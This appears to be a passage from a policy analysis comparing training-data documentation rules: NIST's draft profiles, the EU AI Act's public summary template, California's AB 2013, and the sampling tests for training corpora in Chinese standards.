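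The model profile also contains drafting errors that affect conformity. Version information is conditionally required, but the profile refers to fields 1.7.1 and 1.7.3 for the conditions. Field 1.7.1 gives the model's web address, and field 1.7.3 does not exist. The intended fields are probably the version identifier and the release date, but those are only recommended. NIST can easily correct this, but until it does, two assessors could disagree about whether a record without a version number conforms.

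A model record describes each training dataset according to the dataset profile, but the developer can relax the profile's requirements when it lacks the information or cannot reveal it. A developer that trains on another company's data may have a good reason to use the first exception. The second exception has no test for what "cannot" means, so a developer could use it whenever disclosure would be inconvenient.

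### The shortest record that conforms

Imagine that Harbour AI has collected text from the web to train a language model. It calls the dataset H3 and does not let outsiders use it. The company wants to claim conformity with the default dataset profile and publish as little as possible. It could publish this:

| Field | Why the company includes it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Readers must be able to identify the dataset | H3 |
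| Description | Required | Scraped text |
| Version of this document | Required | 1 |
| Type of data | Composition is required | Text |
| Method of acquisition | Provenance is required | Web scraping |
| Sensitive data | The company knows that H3 contains personal information | Names, email addresses and phone numbers |
| Period described | The text describes events in a particular period | Unknown |
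| Validation | H3 has an intended use | Staff read 100 random documents and judged 94 usable |
| Risk analysis | Similar datasets have caused documented harm | Models may repeat personal details: one did so in 2 of 1,000 tests |

The entries come to 36 words. The profile expressly allows "unknown" as an answer for the period. The company can leave out the dataset's version and release date, and the licence is only recommended, because outsiders cannot obtain the dataset. If the company offered H3 for download under a licence, it would have to add all three.

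A reader learns that H3 contains personal details and that a model has occasionally repeated some of them, which is useful to anyone who wants to build on that model, but not which websites the text came from, how much there is, which languages it covers, when the company collected it or what the company filtered out. The draft standard only recommends listing data sources, and it makes reporting the dataset's size optional.

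The most informative entries are required only under certain conditions, and the company has some control over whether those conditions apply. A company that successfully denied every condition could stop after the fifth entry, having published only seven words. The field on sensitive data is required if the dataset is "known" to contain personal information, so a company that never looked could leave it out. The draft does not specify whose knowledge counts, though an assessor might argue that everybody knows a large collection of web pages contains names. A company could also dispute whether another dataset is "similar" enough to trigger a risk analysis. It is also unclear whether training a general-purpose model counts as a defined task, since the profile's examples are narrower, such as translation.

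A better condition would depend on something the company did. For example, the profile could require every developer of a text dataset to state whether it searched for personal information, how it searched, and what it found. "We did not search" would be a valid and informative answer.

### Stricter assessment schemes

According to a footnote in the draft, an assessment scheme (the rules a certifier or buyer uses to assess documents) can also require more information by making a recommended field compulsory. Suppose a hospital group buys only models whose training dataset records include every recommended subfield in the default profile. Harbour AI would have to add who created H3, where the text came from, whether anyone annotated it, and how the company documented the dataset and checked that the record was accurate. Without these additions, the 36-word record would still conform to the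 standard, but the hospitals would reject it.

This arrangement suits a committee that can agree on which facts matter but not on who should have to publish them. It also leaves buyers with the hard decision of which fields to make compulsory. If every big buyer chooses a different set, developers will have to satisfy several schemes at once, which is the kind of duplication a standard should prevent.

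Even the stricter scheme would not guarantee a list of websites. When a developer does not know the specific sources or has too many to list, the profile recommends giving general information about the kinds of source and how they came to be included. A description such as "public web pages that our crawler found by following links" would be enough.

### What software can check

Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that developers publish each record in both human-readable and machine-readable versions. Each field in a machine-readable file has a fixed name and place, so a program can find the licence without interpreting a paragraph. Fields that need free text can hold it under a fixed label. The draft does not specify a file format and does not yet include its planned example of a machine-readable record.

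Several formats already exist. Croissant describes the files in a dataset and how they are organised, so that training software can load them. Others extend the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that companies use to check whether their products contain one with a known security flaw. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Rajbahadur and colleagues write that companies often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and origins, and CycloneDX for managing security flaws.

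Rajbahadur and colleagues, who helped extend SPDX to AI, object that model cards and formats like Croissant often describe AI components in isolation from the software around them. Their working group began in 2021 and had met 82 times by May 2024, with 92 participants. It considered 103 possible fields and settled on 20 for models, five of them required, and 18 for datasets, six of them required. The group put adoption ahead of completeness and chose required fields that most real projects could fill in. The result became part of SPDX 3.0 in April 2024.

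The group evaluated the extension by comparing it with laws and ethical standards, mapping it to six industrial uses, interviewing ten practitioners and running a case study at a multinational company. In the case study, the format covered the items on ethical and legal checklists and could be used to generate parts of model cards. These are good tests of whether a format has the right fields, but they do not show whether developers fill them in correctly.

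Machine-readable records make some tasks practical that would otherwise take too long. If researchers found illegal images in a public dataset, a company that uses 40 AI models could search the models' records for that dataset in seconds, while reading 40 technical reports might take a week. The search works only if the developers named their training datasets and all used the same identifier for this one.

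Software can also reject a record that lacks a required field or gives an impossible release date, such as 30 February. It can check that a link works or that a table of token counts adds up. But it will accept a valid release date that is wrong, or "various sources" as a description of where the data came from. Someone with access to the developer's evidence has to find those faults. The default profiles include an optional cryptographic signature, which can show that a file has not changed but not that its contents are accurate.

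Conditional fields cause a further problem for software. If a record has no entry for sensitive data, the dataset may contain none, or the developer may have left out a required field. Neither a program nor a reader can tell which, because the default profile has no field for stating whether the condition applies. Adding a compulsory yes/no question for each condition would solve this with little extra work.

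In October 2026, NISO (2026), an American standards body for libraries and publishing, announced that it would develop another format, a metadata model for provenance and attribution in AI systems. If standards groups do not coordinate their field names, developers will have to enter the same facts several times.

### How much to leave optional

Amironesei and Dunietz explain that they kept the base templates flexible because the same templates have to work for every kind of organisation, dataset and model. A university that publishes 500 photographs of flowers has little use for fields on risk and monitoring. The documents are also public, so customers, competitors and attackers could all read what a developer enters in a required field. Since the standard is voluntary, developers that find it too demanding can ignore it.

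The 2025 outline recommended that organisations provide every field in the templates but required none of them. It kept the detailed subfields in appendices that would not have counted towards conformity. Under the 2026 draft, a record can fail to conform, and developers can claim conformity with the detailed profiles, but NIST made most of the main fields in the base templates optional.

Industry groups had asked for flexibility. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business association, sent its comments on 17 October. In the published version, Richards (2025) praises the outline's model template but recommends less prescriptive language. Richards also asks NIST to drop the types of algorithm, the number of parameters and the hyperparameters (settings that developers choose for training). NIST kept all three as optional items, but neither default profile requires them. BSA (2025), a software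 industry association, called for tiered documentation and better protection of proprietary information.

Richards also warns that detailed records of training data could break licence agreements and expose companies to lawsuits. The licence problem is a good reason to let a developer mark a name "withheld", but not to let it omit the field without comment. The lawsuit argument is weaker. If a company copied books unlawfully, the legal risk comes from the copying, and the writers of those books are among the people who most need the record. Companies that acted lawfully may still face expensive claims, but that is a better argument for confidential inspection than for keeping no record.

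The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation, mostly wanted NIST to go further. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the center asked for more practical advice, including on how to choose which data processing steps to document in detail. It also wanted separate treatment of data for pre-training, later training and evaluation, and disclosure of any overlap between training and test data. The default model profile now meets part of this request by recommending a separate entry for each use of a dataset, but it has no field for overlap.

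The organisation's main objection was that the outline left out whole AI systems. The draft still leaves them out. It defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, so a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests is outside the scope. NIST argues that researchers have studied system documentation less, and that it has found no principled way to include some components without including all of them. The Center for Democracy & Technology replies that several research frameworks for documenting systems already exist, and that many serious risks come from how components interact.

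NIST's narrow scope makes sense for a model that people can download, because they may run it without the filter. But someone who uses a chatbot over the internet gets the model and the filter together, and a record of the model alone could make the product look more dangerous than it is. Readers of that record could also miss that the company has since weakened the filter. Documenting a complete system may be too difficult for now, but a developer could at least state whether it tested the model with a filter and, if so, which version. An assessor could check both facts against the test records.

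## Public summaries of training data

Most of the documentation that the AI Act requires for general-purpose models goes to authorities and business customers, but the training-data summary must be public. Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider, including providers of open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train its model, using a template from the AI Office. California has had a similar law, AB 2013, since January 2026.

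In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the European Commission says it wants summaries to help copyright holders, and people whose personal data a provider has collected, to enforce their rights. It also expects business customers to use them to judge how diverse the data are, and researchers to use them to study a model's limitations. But the template has to protect trade secrets, and the Act's recitals call for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed".

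### The European template

The template covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. It mixes fixed rules with narrative fields, which a provider answers in its own words:

| Part | Fixed rules and choices | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Model versions, release date, a size band for each type of data, month of the latest data | Kinds of content, languages |
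| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset | Description of the others |
| Commercially licensed data | Yes or no, and the types of data | None |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known | Description of the others |
| Crawled websites | Names of crawlers, dates, list of the largest domains | Crawler behaviour, kinds of website |
| User data | Yes or no, and the types of data | Products that collected the data |
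| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market | Description of any other models |
| Other sources | Yes or no | Description |
| Processing | Whether the provider signed the Code of Practice | How it respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content |

Licensed data need the least detail because the copyright holders who signed the licence already know about it. Other private datasets need little more detail, which leaves a gap. A provider that crawls a newspaper's website, or pays someone to do it, is covered by the rule on listing domains, but a provider that buys a ready-made collection of the same articles from a data broker only has to describe it in general terms if the collection isn't publicly known.

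The summaries report the amount of training text in one of three very wide bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. One model in the middle band may therefore have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another. In July 2026 Maynard, who collects the summaries, compared 11 of them. Six reported more than 10 trillion tokens and five were in the middle band. Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were in the same band as an open model with three billion parameters, so a reader can learn very little about any of them from the band.

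A provider has to name a public dataset if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type that the provider used. The provider measures size after filtering and may not split a dataset to get under the threshold. Suppose the imaginary Harbour AI used 3 trillion tokens of public text, mostly from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages:

| Public dataset | Tokens | Share | Must Harbour AI name it? |
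|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 2,800 billion | 93.3% | Yes |
| Computer code | 120 billion | 4.0% | Yes |
| Books | 60 billion | 2.0% | No |
| Encyclopaedia | 20 billion | 0.7% | No |

Harbour AI could leave a collection of 600,000 books unnamed because, at 100,000 tokens per book, it would total 60 billion tokens, which is below the 90 billion threshold. If the company replaced Common Crawl with pages from its own crawler, its public datasets would total only 200 billion tokens and the threshold would fall to 6 billion. It would then have to name both the books and the encyclopaedia. Whether authors learn about the collection therefore depends on how much unrelated public data the company used.

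### Listing the crawled domains

For websites that a provider crawled, the template requires the names of the top 10% of domains, ranked by the size of the content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Suppose Harbour AI crawled 2 million domains:

| Domains, largest first | Average tokens per domain | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 1 billion | 1.0 trillion |
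| Next 199,000 | 35 million | 7.0 trillion |
| Remaining 1,800,000 | 500,000 | 0.9 trillion |

For the same crawl, a large company would have to list 200,000 domains, which supplied about 90% of the text, while a small company would list 1,000, which supplied 11%.

A local newspaper with 400,000 tokens of articles would appear on neither list, even if Harbour AI used every article, so a site's absence doesn't show that its content went unused. People who write on a shared blogging platform would find only the platform's domain. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

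The ranking is ambiguous. Two weeks after the template came out, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that companies did not know how to measure size, or whether to rank all types of data together or separately. The template calls for a "representative" ranking across types of data, which does not resolve either question.

The choice can change most of the list. An hour of video might take up one gigabyte, enough for about 250 million tokens of plain text. If Harbour AI ranked domains by gigabytes, a website with one hour of holiday video would rank above a newspaper with 200 million tokens of articles, and 150,000 such websites could fill three-quarters of the list.

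It is also unclear whether providers should measure before or after filtering. The 3% rule specifies the size after filtering, but the domain rule refers to the content scraped. The Commission could resolve all of this by telling providers to rank each type of data separately and to count the tokens, images or hours that remain after filtering.

### California's twelve items

AB 2013 covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 that people in California can use, whether free or for a fee. Developers have to post documentation of the training data on their websites, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The law specifies twelve items for the summary but provides no form. Most of them overlap with the European template:

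| AB 2013 | European template |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and the largest crawled domains |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | No equivalent |
| 3. Number of data points, which may be a range | Size bands |
| 4. Types of data points | Types of content |
| 5. Whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | Only as a suggestion for some descriptions |
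| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Yes or no for commercial licences |
| 7. Whether the data include personal information | User data; otherwise a suggestion for some descriptions |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | No equivalent |
| 9. Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why | Copyright opt-outs and illegal content only |
| 10. When the data were collected, and whether collection continues | Dates of crawling and of the latest data |
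| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | No equivalent |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes or no, with the names of some models |

AB 2013 does not define "high-level summary". A developer could describe each dataset separately or all of them together. A developer that crawled 2 million domains could list the source as "publicly available websites". For text, a data point could be a token or a web page, so one developer might report 10 trillion data points and another 15 billion for the same collection.

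An assessor can easily check whether a developer has answered all twelve of California's items. But six of them are wholly or partly yes/no questions, and some of the answers are obvious for a model trained on much of the web, because its training data almost certainly contains copyrighted works and personal information. The items on purpose and cleaning may be more informative, because the developer has to give reasons.

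### Grading the first five summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues divided the European template into individual questions, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether every large public dataset has a link. Of their 242 metrics, 46 concern crawled data, only 14 concern user data, and 30 concern the document as a whole, such as whether it is easy to find.

An evaluator gives each metric 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 otherwise, then multiplies the score by a weight. Questions about the list of large public datasets have a weight of 20, while the date of the latest data has a weight of 1. Metrics for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, and those for accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score. The evaluator skips questions that do not apply. Optional fields count as compulsory to reward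 providers that disclose more, so a summary could meet every requirement and still lose marks.

By January 2026, after an extensive search, they had found five documents to grade:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% | 97.14% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.02% | 71.11% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 86.97% | 94.74% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.50% | 86.01% |
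| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30% | 24.54% |

These results show that even small organisations can complete the template well. They are weak evidence about the average provider, because organisations that publish early probably care more about openness. The wide range of transparency scores also depends on Microsoft's Phi-4 document, a doubtful case because Microsoft had not labelled it as the summary that the AI Act requires. Without it, the lowest score is 82.50%. Bria AI did well partly because it used only licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

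One person scored each summary, and a second reviewed the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but because they did not score separately, this is not evidence that independent assessors would agree. Some metrics also concern whether an answer is accurate, which nobody can verify from a published summary alone.

Small differences in the overall scores mean little. Blankvoort and colleagues describe each overall score as an average of the section scores, but the published figures don't match this. SmolLM3's section scores for usefulness average 69.8%, but its published overall score is 86.01%. Bielik's average 83.5%, but its published score is 71.11%. Plain averages would put Bielik ahead of SmolLM3, reversing the published order. The published scores presumably include some further weighting.

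The researchers blame much of the difficulty on the narrative fields. Providers answered the same field in very different forms, so the evaluators had to allow for wide variation. The evaluators also did not know why the Commission had included some fields and not others, so they found it hard to decide what an ideal answer would contain. SpeakLeash referred readers to separate papers for details of its public datasets. Microsoft answered a field about the data it had used by writing that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

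Some problems in the summaries have causes other than narrative fields. Hugging Face, for example, left out one field on synthetic data and put its contents in the next, a mistake that software could have caught. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend a guide to the expected answers and a central website with an online form. The Commission would find it hard to remove the narrative fields altogether, because the Act's recitals call for a template that lets providers give the summary in narrative form.

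### What providers have published

Since August 2025, developers have had to publish a training data summary with each new model. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published any. Open Future, a European think tank, suggested in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that companies were delaying until enforcement began and waiting for someone else to publish the first full summary.

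That explanation fits what happened next. Blankvoort's colleagues at Trinity College Dublin keep a public record of the summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the position on 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, of which it had graded 64, and 46 models without one. Its figures for some well-known developers are:

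| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |

Smaller organisations got the best grades. One of Pleias's summaries got an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France also did well. In August the lab had found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published summaries too.

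The count of missing summaries is preliminary. It may be too high, because one summary can cover several models if its contents are identical for all of them, and because the documents are hard to find. OpenAI, for example, linked its summaries from a general help page on the AI Act. The count may also be too low, because the list omits models from Alibaba and Moonshot, two large Chinese developers for which the lab has no summaries.

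A company can disclose a great deal and still not publish the summary that European law requires. IBM had the top score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, but the lab found no such summary for four of IBM's Granite models.

### A summary in detail

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the company released the model in the EU. It follows the template's order and puts text, images, audio and video all in the largest size band. It names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and three earlier OpenAI models that generated training data. Several other entries would give an assessor trouble:

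| Field | OpenAI's entry | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Text from Common Crawl | No version, and no image, audio or video datasets |
| Commercial licences | "Other", a box that OpenAI added | The template allows only yes or no |
| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | OpenAI was founded in December 2015 |
| Most relevant domains | Categories, such as research repositories and government resources | No domain names |
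| Latest data | Some data "collected no later than 6 August 2026" | Other data could be more recent |

Common Crawl publishes new collections regularly, and OpenAI did not say which ones it used. If it had, a publisher could have looked for its own website in them.

OpenAI's list of public datasets may also be incomplete. OpenAI states that it used public datasets of images, audio and video, but names none. It can leave them all out only if none exceeds 3% of the public data of its type. That would require at least 34 datasets of each type, since 33 datasets of 3% add up to only 99%. This is possible, but if OpenAI used fewer, the list is incomplete. The AI Office could check by requesting the number of datasets of each type and the size of the largest.

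The crawling dates are also puzzling, because nobody could have crawled websites for OpenAI in 2013. Either the entry includes pages that someone else had already collected, which belong in another part of the template, or it gives the dates of the pages instead of the crawl.

In its answers about user data, OpenAI ticked "No" for interactions with the model and "Yes" for its other products, and explained that it may train on conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings. Both answers may be correct, because nobody outside OpenAI could use GPT-6 Astra before its release. But someone who reads only the first answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI did not train the model on users' conversations.

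Like OpenAI, other providers left out the domains. In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. It also found that some summaries described measures a company "may" take, so readers could not tell whether it had taken them. The domain rule is one of the template's most specific requirements, and anyone can see when a summary lists categories instead of domain names. The rule's wording still needs work, but that does not explain why providers published no list of domains.

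AI Accountability Lab's percentage scores can hide a missing required item. Its *GPT-5.5* (2026) gave OpenAI's summary for that model 73.11% for transparency on crawled data because good answers on minor points offset the missing domain list, which the evaluators marked as a serious problem. Percentages are useful for comparing summaries, but a conformity assessment would have to treat a missing required item as a failure.

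Version control is also weak. The template requires summaries to link to any earlier versions so that readers can see what has changed. The lab graded a GPT-5.5 summary dated 26 June, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July and still labelled version 1.

Providers have to update a summary every six months if further training changes its content, or sooner if the change is significant. When the template came out, Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might present new models as updates of old ones, because models released before August 2025 need no summary until August 2027. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-6 Astra but states that it also applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so readers will need the updates to know whether it still does.

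In the August requests that Euractiv reported, the Commission began with the simplest failure, in which a provider publishes no summary. Under its notice, the AI Office may also check whether a provider has completed the template correctly and request corrections, but it will not check individual works. The obvious next step would be to tell providers whether they may list categories instead of domain names. If the AI Office accepts categories, other companies have little reason to list domain names.

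OpenAI's European summary would satisfy much of AB 2013, since California sets no minimum level of detail. It would not satisfy all of it, because it does not say when OpenAI first used each dataset or directly state whether the data include copyrighted works. Conversely, a developer could comply with AB 2013 without naming its crawler or describing how it handles opt-outs, although website owners need both pieces of information to keep their pages out of future training.

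### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Developers object that a detailed summary would help their competitors. Choosing and combining data takes a lot of money and skill, and a competitor that knew exactly how a developer had done it could copy the method without paying for the experiments. The European template therefore does not require the exact proportions of each source. A list of 200,000 domains would reveal much less about a company's choices than the proportions or filtering rules would. Website owners can also often see in their own records which crawlers have visited.

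xAI has taken the objection to court. On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, it sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In *xAI v. Bonta*, the company argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. The judge found that xAI had described the value of training data in general terms but had not shown that the law would force it to reveal a particular secret. On free speech, the judge considered that the law requires companies to disclose facts about datasets, not express opinions about them. The ruling was preliminary, so a company with better evidence of a specific secret might still succeed. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

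xAI has since published European summaries for two of its models. This makes it harder to argue that any public account of training data would destroy its business, but it doesn't settle the Californian case. The European template lets a company keep some private datasets unnamed, whereas AB 2013 requires their sources or owners. The complaint about vagueness has some merit, given how much "high-level summary" leaves open. California could answer it by adopting a form with defined units, which would also make the disclosures more useful.

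### Could developers list every copyrighted work?

Some copyright holders want far more than a summary. AB 412, a California bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, called for developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used in training and to answer requests from copyright holders.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, opposed the bill and argued that developers could not realistically comply. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes something or takes a photograph, and no register covers every work. A single web page can contain an article, a photograph and 50 reader comments, each with a different owner, and often nothing on the page identifies them. The cost would also be hardest on small developers, who cannot afford large legal departments.

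This is a good argument against a complete list of works, but a weaker one against answering individual requests. Harbour AI could not identify every author on 2 million domains, but if it kept a list of the domains, it could search that list for one newspaper in seconds. The Commission recommends that providers answer such requests voluntarily. A standard could require them to answer and set a deadline for the reply.

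Because other websites copy newspaper articles, Harbour AI could truthfully answer that it never crawled the newspaper's domain and still have trained on hundreds of the newspaper's articles. Searching the training text itself would find many of these copies, but it would cost more, and the newspaper would have to supply the articles.

### Why developers chose the data

Another criticism, made by Orr (2026) in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, is that current mandates do not reveal the practices, standards and reasons behind the data, which governments and researchers also need to know to hold AI companies to account. Orr questions the common assumption that knowing what is in a dataset is enough.

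The European template largely supports this. A provider has to list the languages in its data, but not explain why it collected so little Estonian or how much it thought would be enough. The 242-metric assessment even discourages explanations in one field. A provider loses marks for clarity if it includes its purposes for choosing the content in its description of that content, and GPT-5.5's summary lost marks this way. The rule makes answers easier to compare, but a summary with no other place for reasons gives readers less of what Orr wants.

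As written, AB 2013 is better, because it requires developers to explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned them. But it doesn't prescribe a form, so "to make the model more helpful" is probably enough. The European Model Documentation Form has a field for the reasons behind the main training choices, but only authorities can request that information.

The reasons for a decision are harder to test than domain names. A developer can write a plausible explanation after making the decision, and two assessors may disagree about whether it is adequate. A standard could instead require the developer to keep a record made at the time of the decision, including the options considered and any test results used. The record might show, for example, that the developer compared two amounts of Estonian text and chose the smaller because the scores were nearly equal. The public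 summary could then give the choice and the main reason, and an assessor with access to the records could check that the comparison took place.

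## Sampling tests on training data in Chinese standards

Chinese standards set a pass mark for what training data contain, and developers apply it by checking random samples. The European and Californian summaries only describe the data.

In February 2024, TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, set numerical thresholds in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "GB/T" prefix means that the standard is recommended, not binding. CSET has translated it into English (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

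| Test | TC260-003 | GB/T 45654 |
|---|---|---|
| Each source | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content | The same |
| Sample checked by hand | At least 4,000 items from the whole corpus, at least 96% acceptable | At least 4,000 items of each type of data, at least 96% acceptable |
| Sample checked by software | At least 10% of the corpus, at least 98% acceptable | At least 10% of each type of data, at least 98% acceptable |

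The percentages have stayed the same, but two tests have changed status. TC260-003 requires all three. GB/T 45654 requires only the 5% limit and puts the two sampling tests on the finished corpus in an appendix of reference methods. A companion standard on training data, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on the same day as GB/T 45654. Its Chinese text, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), puts both sampling tests back in the main body.

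Sampling each type of data separately is an improvement on taking one sample from the whole corpus. If 99% of a corpus is text, a single sample of 4,000 items will include only about 40 images, sound recordings and videos combined. Under GB/T 45654, a developer that uses all four types checks 16,000 items, 4,000 of each type. GB/T 45652, which is also in force, calls for only one sample from all the data.

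### Checking a source before and after collection

A source can be a website's domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. Before collecting from a source, the developer assesses a random sample of its content and must not collect from it if more than 5% is illegal or unhealthy. The developer repeats the check on the collected data and must not train on them if they exceed the limit. It must also filter all the data before training.

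GB/T 45654 sets no sample size for these checks. If 10% of a website's pages are unacceptable, a developer that checks 20 pages has a 39% chance of finding at most one unacceptable page, which keeps the site within the limit. If the developer checked 1,000 pages, the site would almost certainly fail. An assessor later examines at least 10% of the developer's records of these checks, but a record of a 20-page sample would satisfy the standard's wording.

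The developer also needs records of where the data came from and what entitled it to use them. The reference methods specify how many of these an assessor examines:

| Origin of the data | Record | Assessor's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | Compliance with the licence, or an authorisation | 10% of the datasets |
| Collected by the developer | Time and source of collection | 1,000 items |
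| Bought from a supplier | Contract, the supplier's assurances and evidence, and the developer's review of them | 10% of the transactions |
| Entered by users | Users' authorisation | 10% of the items, or 1,000 |

Every sampled record has to pass. The assessor also picks 100 of the 1,000 self-collected items and checks that nobody had forbidden their collection, for example through a website's instructions to crawlers. If 1% of the collected pages came from websites that had forbidden collection, a sample this small would still pass 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

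GB/T 45652 requires developers to record the web addresses of data from the internet. These records are more detailed than the European list of the largest domains, but developers keep them internally and do not have to publish them.

The same standard requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, but does not make clear what counts as a source. If a source is a domain, as in GB/T 45654, no developer could use more than 100 websites for its text in one language. If a source is a broader category, such as websites or users, almost any developer could comply. The evaluation method seems closer to the second reading.

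### The arithmetic of 4,000 items

Factories have long used acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects part of a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch on the result. A mark of 96% on 4,000 items allows at most 160 unacceptable ones. If p is the true share of unacceptable items in the corpus, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(4000, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to k = 160

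Here C(4000, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 4,000. The results are:

| Truly acceptable | Expected unacceptable items in the sample | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 0.2% |
| 95.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 96% | 160 | 52% |
| 96.5% | 140 | 96% |
| 97% | 120 | Over 99.9% |

The test therefore separates a 95% corpus from a 97% corpus very reliably, whatever the realistic size of the corpus, because its precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. It also takes little labor, since one person spending a minute on each item could finish in 67 hours.

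A corpus exactly at the pass mark passes only about half the time, so a careful developer would aim for at least 96.5%. But neither sampling test limits the number of attempts, so a careless developer could keep drawing samples until one passes. If 95.5% of the corpus is acceptable, a developer that draws ten samples has a roughly even chance that at least one will pass. A committee could close this gap by requiring the developer to record every sample it draws, including the failures.

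None of the three documents defines an "item", and the choice of unit can affect the result as much as the threshold does. A developer could sample either paragraphs or whole web pages and still comply with the text. Suppose one paragraph in 500 is unacceptable and each page has 25 paragraphs. If the developer samples paragraphs, 99.8% are acceptable and the corpus passes easily. If it samples pages and the bad paragraphs are scattered at random, 4.9% of pages contain at least one, and the corpus nearly always fails.

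### Rare content

The test allows up to 4% of pages to be unacceptable, which is 600 million pages in a corpus of 15 billion web pages. It also treats all unacceptable pages alike, so instructions for a terrorist attack count no more than an insult about someone's home region.

A sample of this size usually contains no example of rare material. If a certain kind of content occurs once in 100,000 items, the chance that none of it appears among 4,000 is

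(1 − 0.00001)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

The same corpus would contain 150,000 such pages. Even if the reviewer finds one, the corpus can still pass, because the test allows 160. The developer would have to check about 300,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Searching the whole corpus with software makes more sense for rare content, provided someone knows what to search for.

### What counts as unacceptable

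GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks:

- Eight concern "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, but also terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation.
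- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical information.

In TC260-003, an item sampled in the corpus tests is acceptable only if it contains none of the 31 security risks listed in Appendix A. The 5% limit on illegal and harmful content in a data source covers the first 29 of these risks.

Many people outside China would object to a test that removes political criticism from training data, and the sampling arithmetic does not address that objection. However, the unit, random sample, threshold and record would work the same way in a test for other content, such as malware.

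The subject does affect how well the test works, because reviewers will agree more readily on whether a page contains pornography than on whether it harms the national image. A disagreement over one item in 100 can change the result. If one reviewer would reject 3.5% of a corpus and another 4.5%, the table above shows that the corpus would pass 96% of the time with the first and 7% with the second. Neither sampling test includes a second reviewer or a measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa, and there appear to be no published figures on how often reviewers agree. But developers must write procedures for recognising the 31 risks in a model's answers, and these could also help reviewers of training data.

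Stricter tests also cover some of the risks. Infringing someone's rights over personal information is one of the 31, so the content test would tolerate it in up to 160 items. But another reference method in GB/T 45654 has the assessor look for personal information in 4,000 items and allows none that contain it without consent or another legal basis. If only 1% of the items contained personal information without a legal basis, the sample would include about 40 of them and the corpus would fail. For a large collection of web pages, the result must depend mostly on how generously the assessor interprets "another legal basis".

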